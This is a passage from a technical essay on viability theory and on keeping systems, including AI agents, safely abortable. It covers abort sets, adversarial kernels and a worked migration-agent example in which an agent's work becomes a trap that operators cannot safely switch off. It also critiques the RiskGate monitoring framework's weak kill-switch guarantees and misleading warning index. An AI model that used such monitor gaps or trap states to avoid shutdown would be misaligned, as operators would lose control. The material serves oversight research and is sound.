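The abortable set requires only that the abort take a finite time. The cloud agent with 446 servers needs 446 hours to abort, more than 18 days, which is too slow to help an operator who has just discovered an intruder using the servers.

A stricter requirement is that the system can reach S within a time limit T, as in Aubin's T-capture basins. The aircraft with six units of fuel and a runway four steps away can abort, but not within three steps. An aircraft can abort within T steps if d exceeds neither f nor T. Aviation rules set a limit of this kind for twin-engined airliners, which must stay within a certain flying time of a suitable airport.

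The states from which the system can reach S within T steps also form a controlled-invariant set. Outside S, taking the first action on a shortest route to S leaves one step fewer to go, and inside S, doing nothing keeps the system in the set. A filter can therefore limit how long an abort takes, but this restricts the agent more. If every wind-down must finish within eight hours, the cloud agent can never run more than eight servers, however much money it has.

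*Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017) draws a similar distinction for walking robots between the viability kernel, which contains the states from which a robot can avoid falling, and *capturability*, the ability to come to a stop after a certain number of steps. The analysis uses *capture points*. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) describes a capture point as a point on the ground where the robot can keep its centre of pressure to come to a stop. The centre of pressure is the point at which the ground effectively pushes on the robot. In the simplest model, where the body moves at speed v and constant height h, the capture point is v√(h/g) ahead of the body, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of one metre and a speed of half a metre per second, this is about 16 cm.

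If the robot's foot is not on the capture point, the distance between them grows exponentially until the next step. Suppose this distance doubles in the time a step takes, and a step can move the foothold forward by at most 60 cm. If the capture point is 50 cm ahead of the foot, it will be 100 cm ahead by the time the other foot lands, and a 60 cm step reduces this to 40 cm. The distance then doubles to 80 cm, and the second step reduces it to 20 cm. By the third step it has grown to 40 cm, which is within reach, so the robot can put its foot on the capture point and stop.

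In this model, the robot can stop within N steps if the initial distance is at most 60(1 − 1/2ᴺ) cm, which is 30 cm for one step and 45 cm for two. At exactly 60 cm, the longest possible step returns the distance to 60 cm, so the robot can walk forever but never stop. Above 60 cm, it falls. *Robust walking based on MPC with viability guarantees* (2020) describes the general difference between being able to keep walking and being able to stop. The viability kernel includes its edge, but the set of states from which the robot can stop in a finite number of steps does not. *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* treats the two sets as equivalent for the simple model, which is reasonable because no real robot stays exactly on the edge.

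*Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) adds a time margin to the definition of capturability and concludes that stronger motors and longer steps make a robot more capturable. A faster robot with better equipment can therefore be as able to stop as a slower one.

But a robot that has stopped may still not be in the rest set. Many two-legged robots have to balance actively even when standing still, and collapse if someone cuts the power. To abort its task, such a robot has to sit or lie down first.

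A pause requires less than rest. An operator can safely pause the agent for a time t if, with nobody acting, the system stays in K for that long and is still in an abortable state at the end. Hellmann and colleagues call the states that meet the first condition the basin of survival. They measure its size by simulating the system from random starting states and counting how many stay in K until time t. They don't need to map the basin's shape, so the method works even for systems with very many variables. One of their applications is power grids, where the relevant time is only a few seconds because automatic controls act after that.

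### Floating and rowing

In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) developed a similar classification for the Earth's climate, ecosystems and economy. They wanted to know which states of such a system are safe if the means of managing it might "break away".

They compare humanity to people in a boat on a river. The boat can float with the current, which is the *default flow*, or its crew can row, which is *management*. Part of the river is sunny, meaning desirable, and the rest is dark. Heitzig and colleagues divide the places where the boat can stay in the sun forever into four regions:

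| Region | Route to a place where the boat can float in the sun forever | In terms of the sets above |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | already there | S |
| Glade | through the sun | Capt(K, S) without S |
| Lake | only through the dark | Viab(K) without Capt(K, S) |
| Backwater | none | Viab(K) without Capt(K, S) |

The last column follows Kittel and colleagues' restatement of the theory in terms of viability kernels and capture basins. The trap consists of the lakes and backwaters, where the crew must row repeatedly to stay in the sun.

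As an example of a backwater, Heitzig and colleagues imagine a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail, but have changed the ecosystem so much that it can no longer look after itself. They also ask a more immediate question about climate policy. If regulating energy markets now would transform the economy enough for governments to deregulate later, how long can governments wait to start before only permanent regulation will work? This amounts to asking when the economy will leave the abortable set.

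An agent can get into a lake if its work covers up a problem. Suppose an agent keeps a website running by moving traffic between failing servers. The operators could replace the servers and switch the agent off, but the site would be down for an hour. If K requires the site to be up at all times, the agent is in a lake. The operators must then choose between "uninterrupted desirability" and "eventual safety", which Heitzig and colleagues call the lake dilemma. Kittel and colleagues add that some lakes have a deadline. If the manufacturer is about to stop making compatible servers, the operators will soon lose the chance to stop the agent at all. They could also relax K to allow one planned outage, which would make the agent's state abortable.

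People may prefer not to go to a shelter even when they can reach one. Heitzig and colleagues apply their scheme to a model of the carbon cycle in which management halves the rate at which people take carbon from the land. Society can reach a shelter through the sun from every state in the kernel, but the system settles with more carbon on land if the management continues. People who prefer that outcome have a reason to stay in the glade, which always-abortable behavior permits, even though they remain safe there only as long as the management continues.

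Heitzig and colleagues are also stricter about what counts as a shelter, requiring that a sufficiently small disturbance never push the system out of it. The plain definition of S has no such requirement, which matters for one of Turriff and Broucke's examples, a pendulum that stands upright on a cart and must not tip too far. If the cart's motor is off, a perfectly upright, motionless pendulum stays that way in theory, so this state belongs to S. The motor can bring the pendulum there from anywhere in the kernel, so every state in the kernel is abortable under the plain definition. In practice, the slightest draught would topple the pendulum once the motor was off, so it has no shelter under the stricter definition.

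### Assuming that stopping is safe

A modeller can also make stopping look too easy by assuming that it is always safe. Suppose the model has a STOP action that is available in every state and freezes the system there. Every state in K then has an action that keeps the system in K, so K is controlled invariant and the kernel is all of K. In the braking example, the driver could choose STOP at 20 metres per second, one metre from the wall, and the car would never hit it. This mistake is obvious with a car but easier to make with software, because killing a process does stop the process, though it may not stop whatever the process was controlling.

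Marín and Chaudhary (2026) prove a theorem of this type in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, as part of a framework for supervising AI agents. They have implemented the framework as a Python library called RiskGate. Their starting point is that an agent can become unsafe without exceeding its permissions, for instance by making many small transfers that together amount to fraud. RiskGate therefore allows an action only if the evidence that the agent is behaving normally outweighs, by some margin, an estimate of the risk that nobody can observe directly.

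The state in their model consists mainly of statistics about the agent's recent behavior. It is acceptable if the behavior has not drifted too far from a reference pattern, if the system does not treat different groups of people too differently, and if a measure of instability is low enough. Let V be the set of states that meet all three constraints. A controller called Autopilot adjusts four thresholds, including the limits on drift and unequal treatment. It may leave them as they are, tighten them or activate a kill switch, but it may never loosen them. If θ is the state and u the list of current thresholds, its permitted-action map is

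R(θ) = {u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP},

where u′ ≤ u means that no threshold is looser than before.

Marín and Chaudhary then enlarge V to a set V†, which also contains every state in which the kill switch has been activated. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the viability kernel of V† under this map is not empty. They present this as equivalent to saying that from every state in V† some permitted path stays in V† forever. The second statement is stronger, since it makes the kernel all of V†, but their proof covers it. Autopilot leaves the thresholds unchanged until the state reaches the edge of V, and then selects STOP, which leads to a stopped state that belongs to V† by definition.

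Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak" because it shows only that Autopilot always has a permitted action, not that it can avoid using the kill switch. It is weaker still as a guarantee of safe stopping, because it would hold even if STOP interrupted a bank transfer after the money had left one account and before it reached the other. The model can't represent this harm because its state describes how the agent has been behaving, not what has happened to the accounts. They describe STOP as a controlled exit, after which people take over the recovery, but they don't model what happens next. To show that the exit is safe, they would have to include the accounts in the state, replace STOP with "do nothing" and work out which states are in the rest set.

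The framework is also meant to predict when an agent will leave V. It combines the margins on the three constraints into an index between −1 and 1, fits a straight line to the last 50 values and calculates when the line will reach zero. An index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 per second gives a warning time of about 35 seconds. But the index is a weighted average, with weights of 0.5 for drift, 0.3 for unequal treatment and 0.2 for stability. If the margin for unequal treatment is −0.5 and the other two are at their maximum of 1, the index is 0.55, although the agent has already broken a constraint. Marín and Chaudhary call the predicted time conservative because it tends to be later than the true exit, but this makes it dangerous as a warning. Their framework also checks each constraint separately, which can catch such cases earlier. They leave a quantitative evaluation of these methods for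 later.

Marín and Chaudhary leave as a hypothesis that Autopilot can keep the agent in V without ever using the kill switch. Tightening a threshold does not directly keep the agent in V. If the measured drift is 0.8 and the limit is 1, lowering the limit to 0.7 puts the agent in violation at once. The hope is that a tighter limit blocks more of the agent's unusual actions, which brings its behavior back towards the reference pattern. Marín and Chaudhary suggest that this would work if Autopilot can tighten fast enough compared with the drift. Even then, Autopilot may eventually be unable to tighten further, because the thresholds have a minimum and only a person can loosen them again. The speed of the drift also depends on causes such as model updates, changing inputs and attackers, none of which Autopilot controls.

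## Staying safe whatever the surroundings do

So far, the next state has depended only on the present state and the control. On a real road, a car may also meet a patch of oil, and a migration program shares its databases with other programs. With such a disturbance, written w, the dynamics become

x′ = f(x, u, w).

The modeller only has to specify the set W of values the disturbance may take at any moment, not predict which value it will take. In *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013), Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues designed a controller for a quadrotor in unknown wind and noted that W can also cover errors in the model. If the propeller force in f is wrong by a bounded amount, the error can be treated as another disturbance.

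### A game against the surroundings

To find out whether a control can cope with every disturbance in W, mathematicians imagine an opponent who picks the disturbance. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players*, calls the players Ursula, who picks the disturbance and tries to drive the state out of K, and Victor, who picks the control and tries to keep it in. No opponent picks the real wind, but a controller that can beat Ursula can keep the state in K in any wind that W allows.

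The *discriminating kernel* of K, written Disc(K), contains the states from which Victor can keep the system in K forever whatever Ursula does, provided that he can respond to her current move. For discrete time, Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, characterize it as the largest closed subset D of K with this property:

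for every x in D and every w in W, some u in U(x) gives f(x, u, w) in D.

In continuous time, under technical conditions, the requirement on the next state becomes the tangency condition f(x, u, w) ∈ T_D(x).

If W contains only zero, the condition "for every w" adds no requirement, so the discriminating kernel is the viability kernel. Enlarging W can shrink the discriminating kernel but never expand it, because only Ursula gains options.

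Responding to the current move is easy to picture in a board game but harder in continuous time, where both players act at every instant. The usual solution is a *non-anticipative strategy*, a rule that assigns a control to every possible course of the disturbance. If two courses are identical up to time t, their assigned controls must be too. Victor may therefore use everything that has happened up to now, but nothing that is still to come. A driver who brakes harder as soon as the tyres slip follows such a rule. Cardaliaguet describes Victor as having "a spy" who reports what Ursula is doing. Crück (2008), in *Target problems under state contraints for anisotropic affine dynamics*, explains that a player with such a strategy in a sense "plays second", which is an advantage.

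Cardaliaguet proves, under technical assumptions, that from any state in K outside the discriminating kernel, Ursula has a strategy that forces the system out of K before some deadline, whatever Victor does. Such a state may still be in the viability kernel, so the system may stay in K by luck, but Victor can't guarantee it.

### Who moves first

The smallest example of why the order of moves matters has a single number as its state:

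x⁺ = x + u + w,

where x⁺ is the next state and u and w are each −1 or +1. K contains only the state 0. If Victor sees w before he chooses, he picks u = −w and the state stays at 0 forever, so the discriminating kernel is {0}. If he has to choose before Ursula does, she copies his choice and the state jumps to 2 or −2.

The *leadership kernel* is the set of states from which Victor can stay in K even though he must choose his action before Ursula picks the disturbance. In discrete time it is the largest subset D of K such that, for every x in D, a single u in U(x) keeps f(x, u, w) in D for every w in W. It is empty in the example. The leadership kernel always lies inside the discriminating kernel, because an action that works against every disturbance also works against the one Ursula picks.

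Which kernel applies depends on what information the controller has when it acts. Suppose an agent may delete a file only if no other program is using it. If the agent checks the file and then deletes it, another program can open the file between the two steps, so the agent has in effect acted before its surroundings did. If the agent locks the file before checking it, no other program can open it before the deletion. A safety filter often has to approve an action before it's known what the surroundings will do, so it can approve only actions that work against every w. In the example with K = {0}, there are no such actions, even though the discriminating kernel isn't empty.

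In continuous time the order of moves often stops mattering, because Victor can correct a wrong guess almost at once. Suppose each move in the example shifts the state by a small amount h instead of 1. Victor still commits first, but he pushes down whenever the state is above 0 and up otherwise. The state then never gets further than 2h from 0, and this distance shrinks to zero as the moves become smaller and more frequent. Crück's continuous-time definition of the leadership kernel allows such small excursions by requiring only that Victor be able to stay within any distance ε of K, however small, for any finite time.

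The two kernels are equal under *Isaacs' condition*, which bears the name of the mathematician Rufus Isaacs. It requires that, for every state x and every direction p,

max over w of min over u of ⟨p, f(x, u, w)⟩ = min over u of max over w of ⟨p, f(x, u, w)⟩.

Here ⟨p, f⟩ measures how fast the state moves in the direction p. If p points out of a safe set, the left side is the worst outward speed when Victor responds to Ursula, and the right side is the worst when he commits first. The condition holds whenever the control and the disturbance make separate contributions that add up, as in Crück's models, because Ursula's best move then doesn't depend on Victor's. *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (Hochart, 2019) shows that even without the condition, any set Victor can hold when he commits first is one he can also hold when he responds, though the converse isn't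 guaranteed.

The condition fails if a disturbance can reverse the effect of a control. Suppose a water tank has two unlabelled taps, one hot and one cold, and Ursula can swap the pipes behind them at any moment. The dynamics are x′ = u·w, where x is the temperature relative to a safe maximum and u and w are again −1 or +1. K is the set where x is at most 0. If Victor can see how the pipes run, he can always open the cold tap, so the discriminating kernel is all of K. If he has to choose before Ursula swaps the pipes, she can make every choice heat the water, however quickly he reacts, so the leadership kernel is empty.

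Anyone who relies on a published kernel has to check whether its definition has the control or the disturbance chosen first, because the names vary. Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019), in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, use "discriminating" for a set in which the control is chosen first. Kaynama and colleagues give any advantage to the disturbance to keep their estimate conservative, and also call the result a discriminating kernel.

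### Worse brakes and late commands

The car on the wet road can brake at 5 m/s². Suppose the surface can reduce this by up to 1 m/s² at any moment. In the worst case, braking is always reduced by the full 1 m/s², leaving 4 m/s². At 20 m/s the car then needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop instead of 40. The order of moves doesn't matter because full braking is Victor's best response to every disturbance.

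A car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from the wall, is therefore in the viability kernel but not in the discriminating kernel. Under full braking, it stops with 5 metres to spare on the best road W allows, but hits the wall at about 6 m/s on the worst.

At exactly 50 metres, full braking keeps the car from crossing the edge of the kernel, and the full disturbance keeps it from gaining any margin, so the car follows the edge until it stops at the wall. Cardaliaguet proves something similar for discriminating kernels in general. From a point on the kernel's edge that is not also on the edge of K, Ursula can keep the state as close to the kernel's edge as she likes for a certain time, even against a winning strategy.

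Now suppose that the car brakes only when a remote operator tells it to, and that the command takes half a second to arrive. The car covers another 10 metres in that time, so the operator has to send the command at least 60 metres from the wall. In general, if b is the most braking that the road can take away and τ is the delay, the distance needed is

vτ + v²/(2(a − b)).

The half-second delay adds stopping distance in proportion to the speed, and the weaker braking on the bad road adds it in proportion to the speed squared. As the speed rises from 10 m/s to 30 m/s, the distance added by the delay grows from 5 metres to 15, and the distance added by the weaker braking grows from 2.5 metres to 22.5.

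The formula is for a car that holds its speed until the command arrives. If the software driving it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before then, the car can be doing 21 m/s when braking starts, and it needs about 65 metres in all to stop. The operator therefore has to count the agent's own actions among the disturbances until the command takes effect.

### Aborting at the worst moment

Disturbances require a stricter rest set. The *robust rest set* S_W contains the states in K from which the system stays in K forever if the agent does nothing, whatever disturbances from W occur. For example, an agent may halt and leave a temporary password active. This state belongs to the ordinary rest set S, because in a model without disturbances nobody tries the password, but it doesn't belong to S_W if W includes an intruder who could use it.

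A state is in the *robust abortable set* if some abort procedure brings the system into S_W by a fixed deadline, without leaving K on the way, whatever the disturbance. The deadline may depend on the state but not on the disturbance. Without a deadline, the definition would accept an abort that waits for a customer to log out, even though no one can say in advance when that will happen.

For example, suppose the cloud agent with the prepaid account may have one shutdown command fail, and can try again an hour later. A failure costs the most when all the servers are still running, so with four servers the agent now needs $140 instead of $100. With n servers, it needs 5n(n + 1) + 10n dollars.

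Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, describe a similar set, the states from which a control reaches a target despite every disturbance while respecting constraints on the way. Their definition fixes the entire control in advance, like a shutdown script that issues the same commands whatever happens. A procedure that reacts to events can succeed from more states. For example, a pilot who adjusts to a shifting crosswind can land when a list of rudder movements written before the approach would fail.

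*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) also deals with reaching a target and staying there under any bounded disturbance. The controller stays active after arrival, as when a drone hovers over a landing pad, so the target doesn't have to be a rest set.

Reaching a target by a deadline looks like a different kind of requirement from staying in K, but Crück shows how to turn one into the other by adding a clock to the state. The clock counts down, and the constraints require that it not run out before the system arrives. It plays the same part as the fuel of the aircraft with one open runway. The robust abortable set is therefore also a kind of discriminating kernel, for a larger system, and the theory of kernels applies to it. If "no disturbance" is one of the values in W, the sets are nested:

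S_W ⊆ robust abortable set ⊆ Disc(K) ⊆ Viab(K).

The agent also doesn't choose when a stop is ordered, so Ursula may choose it. The agent works on its task until then, and afterwards the abort procedure runs. Since Ursula can pick any moment, Victor wins only if every state the task passes through is in the robust abortable set. This is always-abortable behavior again, with the disturbances included.

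Planning for hostile timing makes sense even when the operator means well, because people stop programs when something looks wrong, and that can be when a kill does the most damage. Suppose the migration program takes ten seconds over each batch and holds the only copy of its records in memory for half a second. A kill at a random moment would lose records one time in twenty. But an operator may be more likely to kill the program during that half second, because a thousand records have just vanished from the database.

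A delay in the stop command is harmless if something else already keeps the agent within the robust abortable set. If a filter in the car starts braking 50 metres from the wall, with or without an order, the operator can send the command at any time. The extra 10 metres are needed only if the command itself has to start the braking. Delays in the filter's sensors and in the brakes still have to be accounted for.

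### Racing cars and rounding errors

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) tested both kernels on model cars about 10 cm long, on a track 37 cm wide. A planner looked ahead over three stretches of 0.16 seconds each, with speed and steering angle held constant within each stretch. It considered only plans that stayed in the kernel and chose the one that took the car furthest round the track. A second controller then steered the car along that path.

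A computer can store a kernel only for a finite grid of states, and a real car is nearly always somewhere between the grid points, which in this study are 4 cm apart on the coarser grid. Liniger and Lygeros treat this gap as the disturbance, rather than wind or a slippery surface, and let Ursula choose where in the cell around a grid point the car really is. If a grid point is in their discriminating kernel, every state in its cell is safe, at least according to the model. The ordinary viability kernel on the same grid doesn't guarantee this. Victor is allowed to respond to Ursula's choice because cameras measure the car's actual position.

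They simulated 200 seconds of driving, or roughly 23 laps, with each controller, and counted the time steps in which the car was off the track:

| Kernel | Grid | Mean lap (s) | Steps off track, of 10,000 | Time to compute kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 8.77 | 10 | – |
| viability | coarse | 8.57 | 0 | 5 hours |
| discriminating | coarse | 8.60 | 1 | 44 hours |
| viability | fine | 8.39 | 3 | 12 hours |
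| discriminating | fine | 8.41 | 6 | 110 hours |

The cars were faster with either kernel than with none. Using a kernel also cut the planner's median computing time from 44 milliseconds to about one, because the planner had far fewer plans to consider. The discriminating kernel made lap times barely longer than the other kernel did. It didn't reduce violations, but there were too few to tell the two kernels apart on that measure.

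On the real track, each controller drove for 200 seconds with the coarse grid. The viability kernel gave a median lap of 8.86 seconds and 42 violations, and the discriminating kernel gave 8.94 seconds and 46 violations. Liniger and Lygeros conclude that the discriminating kernel leads to a safer driving style. The car did brake earlier before bends, but the violation counts don't show that it was safer. Liniger and Lygeros attribute most of the violations to differences between the real car and the model, which W did not account for because it covered only the rounding error.

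They also put obstacles on the simulated track. In one layout, the car using the viability kernel found its way through, but the discriminating kernel was empty. They attribute this to a cautious allowance for rounding errors and to the fact that the cars in the model could not stop. In an easier layout, both cars got round, with mean laps of 9.07 seconds for the viability kernel and 9.27 seconds for the discriminating kernel.

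### How large a disturbance to allow

W can be chosen badly in two ways, and both occurred in the racing study. If W is too small, the kernel gives false assurance. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake 50 metres from the wall, assuming that it will lose at most 1 m/s² of deceleration, but ice reduces its deceleration by 3 m/s². The calculations were correct for the assumed loss, but the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

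If W is too large, little or nothing is left of the kernel. If the model allows for complete brake failure, only a stationary car is safe. If any number of commands to shut down a server may fail, the cloud agent can never safely run one. *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem* (2018) describes the same dilemma for robots that learn by trial and error. Worst-case bounds shrink the region in which the robot may experiment, but less cautious bounds learned from data may fail to keep it safe if they are inaccurate.

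One compromise is to estimate the bound from measurements and let it vary from state to state, so that a wet bend doesn't make the whole road count as wet. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a quantity at places where nobody has measured it and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method turns these predictions into a range of disturbances for each state, and the kernel has to withstand everything within that range. (The same idea could apply to bounds estimated from an agent's logs.)

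The guarantee is that the bound is correct with probability p at any single state, not at all of them together. If p is 99% and a robot passes through a hundred states with independent errors, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 63%. Errors at neighbouring states tend to occur together, which lowers this figure by an amount that p alone doesn't determine.

New measurements also change the bound, so the safe set must change too. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), recomputing the whole set while the robot is running is infeasible for most realistic systems. An earlier method shrinks the old set to a region where the old assumptions still hold and keeps the robot there until the new set is ready. This region is often much smaller than necessary.

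### Probabilities instead of a worst case

The alternative is to give each disturbance a probability and ask how likely the system is to stay in K if Victor plays as well as possible. Let pₙ(x) be the largest achievable probability of staying in K for n more steps. It is zero outside K, and p₀(x) = 1 for every x in K. For the other values,

pₙ₊₁(x) = max over u of the average of pₙ(f(x, u, w)),

where the average is over the possible disturbances, weighted by their probabilities. This is the leadership kernel's one-step condition with "for some u" replaced by a maximum and "for every w" by an average. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) shows how to compute such probabilities efficiently, including the probability of reaching a target while staying safe, which is what an abort requires.

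*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines a set of safe states, the *stochastic viability kernel*, as the states from which some strategy meets the constraints with probability at least β, a confidence level the modeller chooses. If β is 1 and the disturbance has countably many possible courses, each with positive probability, this is the same as requiring the strategy to meet the constraints for every course.

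Suppose each of the cloud agent's shutdown commands independently has a 1% chance of failing. With four servers and $100, the agent can wind down without an overdraft only if no command fails, which has a probability of about 96%. A balance of $140 covers any single failure and some combinations of less expensive ones, which raises the probability to 99.94%. So $100 is enough if the modeller chooses β = 0.95 but not if they choose 0.99, while $140 is enough for both. No balance is enough for β = 1, because the commands could keep failing for any length of time.

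The main argument for using probabilities is that a worst-case analysis has to either forbid the agent from running servers or set an arbitrary limit on the number of failures. The analysis then treats a disturbance just inside the limit as certain and one just outside as impossible. Many natural models of noise, including the bell curve, have no largest value, so every finite W leaves out something that could occur. Probabilities also let an owner weigh the risk of an overdraft against the cost of keeping another $40 in the account.

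Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that probabilities are often harder to justify than a bound. The 99.94% figure depends on failures being independent. If an outage at the cloud provider makes every command fail for a day, four servers cost $960 before the agent can shut down even one. Attacks are worse still, because an attacker who knows how the agent works can choose the most damaging disturbance, and past frequencies don't predict that choice. A worst-case guarantee holds for any pattern of disturbances within W, including a deliberate one.

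Probabilistic guarantees are also hard to reconcile with a requirement that a system stay safe forever. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each hour has less than a 1% chance of failing within a year, but it will almost certainly fail eventually. Such guarantees therefore usually cover a limited period. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) is a paper on safe sets of this kind.

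A safety filter for a stochastic kernel needs extra care because the system can leave the kernel through bad luck alone. The cloud agent with four servers and $100 is in the kernel for β = 0.95, but if its next command fails, it will have four servers and $60, and an overdraft will be unavoidable. A filter that checks only the current state can also allow small risks that add up. If it allows a 1% risk of failure every hour, the agent has a 63% chance of failing within a hundred hours, even though every decision followed the rule. To prevent this, the filter has to track the total risk it has allowed and block further risky actions once that total reaches a limit.

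## How the sets are computed

A few lines of algebra gave the braking parabola and the minimum balance for the cloud account. Most systems are too complicated for that, so a computer has to search for the sets. If there are finitely many states and actions, it can find them exactly. Otherwise it has to approximate them, and if a set is slightly too large, some doomed states will be treated as safe. Making the set slightly too small avoids this, but the agent will then be more cautious than necessary.

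### Removing states and adding states

To find the viability kernel of a finite system, the computer works by elimination:

1. Start with all the states in K.
2. Remove every state in which each available action may lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The word "may" covers actions with several possible outcomes. The agent must choose before it knows the outcome, so strictly speaking the result is the leadership kernel, which equals the viability kernel if each action has only one outcome. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses this rule to test whether a simulated agent with a limited budget can keep operating. The rule ignores probabilities, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one.

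The algorithm never removes a state that belongs to the kernel. Each kernel state has an action that is certain to lead to a kernel state, so the algorithm could remove it only after removing another kernel state. This means no kernel state can be the first to be removed, so all of them remain. When the algorithm stops, every remaining state has an action that is certain to stay in the set, so the set is controlled invariant and is therefore the kernel. The kernel is a *greatest fixed point*, meaning the largest set that step 2 leaves unchanged. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so the number of states limits the number of rounds.

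The abortable set comes from the reverse procedure:

1. Start with the rest set S.
2. Add every state in K that has an action certain to lead into the set found so far.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

This produces a *least fixed point*, the smallest set that contains S and that step 2 does not enlarge. If actions have uncertain outcomes, this set is the robust abortable set.

### A migration agent

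Suppose an agent moves an online shop from an old database to a new one, and K requires that no record or order ever be lost. The agent can be in seven states without having failed:

| State | Situation | Actions and where they may lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | old database live | stay (A), start (B) |
| B | backup made, move under way | undo (A), continue (C) |
| C | old database half dismantled, backup intact | restore the backup (A), delete the backup (P), route orders by hand (G) |
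| G | agent routes every order by hand | keep routing (G), finish (E or failure) |
| P | backup being deleted | none that prevents H |
| H | old database half dismantled, no backup | finish (E or failure), wait (failure) |
| E | new database live | stay (E) |

Waiting in B, C or G also leads to failure, because new orders pile up in a queue until it overflows. The table omits these waits because they never help the agent. A and E are the only rest states. In G, the agent looks up old records in the backup and sends each new order to the right place itself. It can no longer restore the backup, because that would erase the orders that have come in since.

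The removal algorithm starts with all seven states. The first round removes H, where finishing may fail and waiting is certain to fail. P survives this round because it leads to H, which was still in the set when the round began. The second round removes P. The third round removes nothing, since B and C can return to A, and the agent can stay in G by routing orders forever. The kernel is {A, B, C, E, G}.

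The growth algorithm starts with {A, E}. Its first round adds B, where the agent can undo the move, and C, where it can restore the backup. The second round adds nothing, because the only way out of G or H is to finish, which may fail. The abortable set is therefore {A, B, C, E}. G is a trap, in which the shop can stay open for as long as the agent keeps working but nobody can safely switch the agent off.

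The difference shows in what the agent may do at C:

| Safe set that the filter uses | Actions it permits at C |
|---|---|
| K | restore the backup, route by hand, delete the backup |
| kernel | restore the backup, route by hand |
| abortable set | restore the backup |

A filter that uses K allows the agent to delete the backup, because nothing has failed yet in P.

The calculation also shows that an agent starting in A can never reach E under either of the stricter filters, because every route there includes a step that may fail. The shop needs a better procedure, such as a trial switch at C that leads either to E or, if a test fails, back to C with the backup intact. Both outcomes lie in the abortable set, so even the strictest filter would permit it.

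Heim and Spröwitz use a version of the removal algorithm that works on pairs of states and actions. It deletes each pair that leads out of the current set, and drops a state once it has no pairs left. The pairs that remain at the end form the permitted-action map, so it needs no separate calculation. In their models of a running leg, nearly every pair that avoided an immediate fall remained, except in corner cases. Checking one step ahead would have been almost enough for those legs, but it fails badly for the car and the migration.

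### What happens if the computer stops early

The removal algorithm can give an unsafe result if it is stopped early. After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can guarantee n more steps in K. This set is a *finite-horizon kernel*, and it can include states from which the agent cannot guarantee staying in K any longer than that. If the algorithm had stopped after one round in the migration example, the set would still have included P, and a filter using that set would have let the agent delete the backup.

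The growth algorithm is safe to interrupt. After n rounds, it has found the states from which the agent can certainly reach the rest set within n steps. These states are all abortable, and their abort plans use only states already found. Stopping early leaves out only states from which an abort takes longer than n steps.

The cloud account shows the difference in dollars. With four servers running, the agent needs $100 to wind down without an overdraft. Suppose the computer stops after a given number of rounds:

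| Rounds | Balances accepted by the removal algorithm | Balances accepted by the growth algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 or more | none |
| 1 | $40 or more | none |
| 2 | $70 or more | none |
| 3 | $90 or more | none |
| 4 | $100 or more | $100 or more |

The removal algorithm accepts states with too little money until the fourth round. The growth algorithm accepts no state with four servers until the fourth round, because shutting down all four takes four steps.

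An algorithm that approximates the kernel with finite-horizon sets therefore approaches it from outside, so its sets can include states from which failure is eventually unavoidable. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on such a sequence of shrinking sets. One advantage is that each training target is a yes or no, so the targets stay on the same scale however long the horizon is. Under the method's assumptions the sets converge to the kernel, but at any finite horizon even perfect training can leave some of these unsafe states in the set.

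### Inner and outer approximations

An *inner approximation* of a set lies entirely inside it, and an *outer approximation* contains it. A filter should rely on an inner approximation of the kernel or the abortable set. An outer approximation of the kernel is useful for ruling out states, because every state outside it is doomed.

An approximation of a set of dangerous states should err by being too large. Wetzlinger and Althoff compute outer approximations of the states that cannot avoid an obstacle, and inner approximations of the states from which a controller can reach a goal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the two problems are interchangeable in theory but often not in practice. Converting one into the other requires taking the complement of a set. The compact shapes that make the calculations fast are usually convex, meaning that they have no dents or holes, but their complements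 generally are not convex.

For use in a filter, an approximation that lies inside the kernel must also be controlled invariant or come with a backup plan for each state. For example, the states in which a car is at least 100 metres from the wall and doing at most 20 m/s are all in the kernel, because with brakes of 5 m/s² the car needs at most 40 metres to stop. But a car moving towards the wall at exactly 100 metres leaves this set whatever the driver does, so a filter that permitted only actions that keep the car in the set would have no action to permit.

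### Laying a grid over a continuous system

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a computer can't check every state. Patrick Saint-Pierre's viability kernel algorithm covers the state space with a grid of points and applies the removal algorithm to those. An action rarely leads from one grid point exactly to another, so the algorithm enlarges the set of possible next states by a small radius to ensure that it always includes at least one grid point. A point stays in the set if some action leads to within that radius of another point still in the set.

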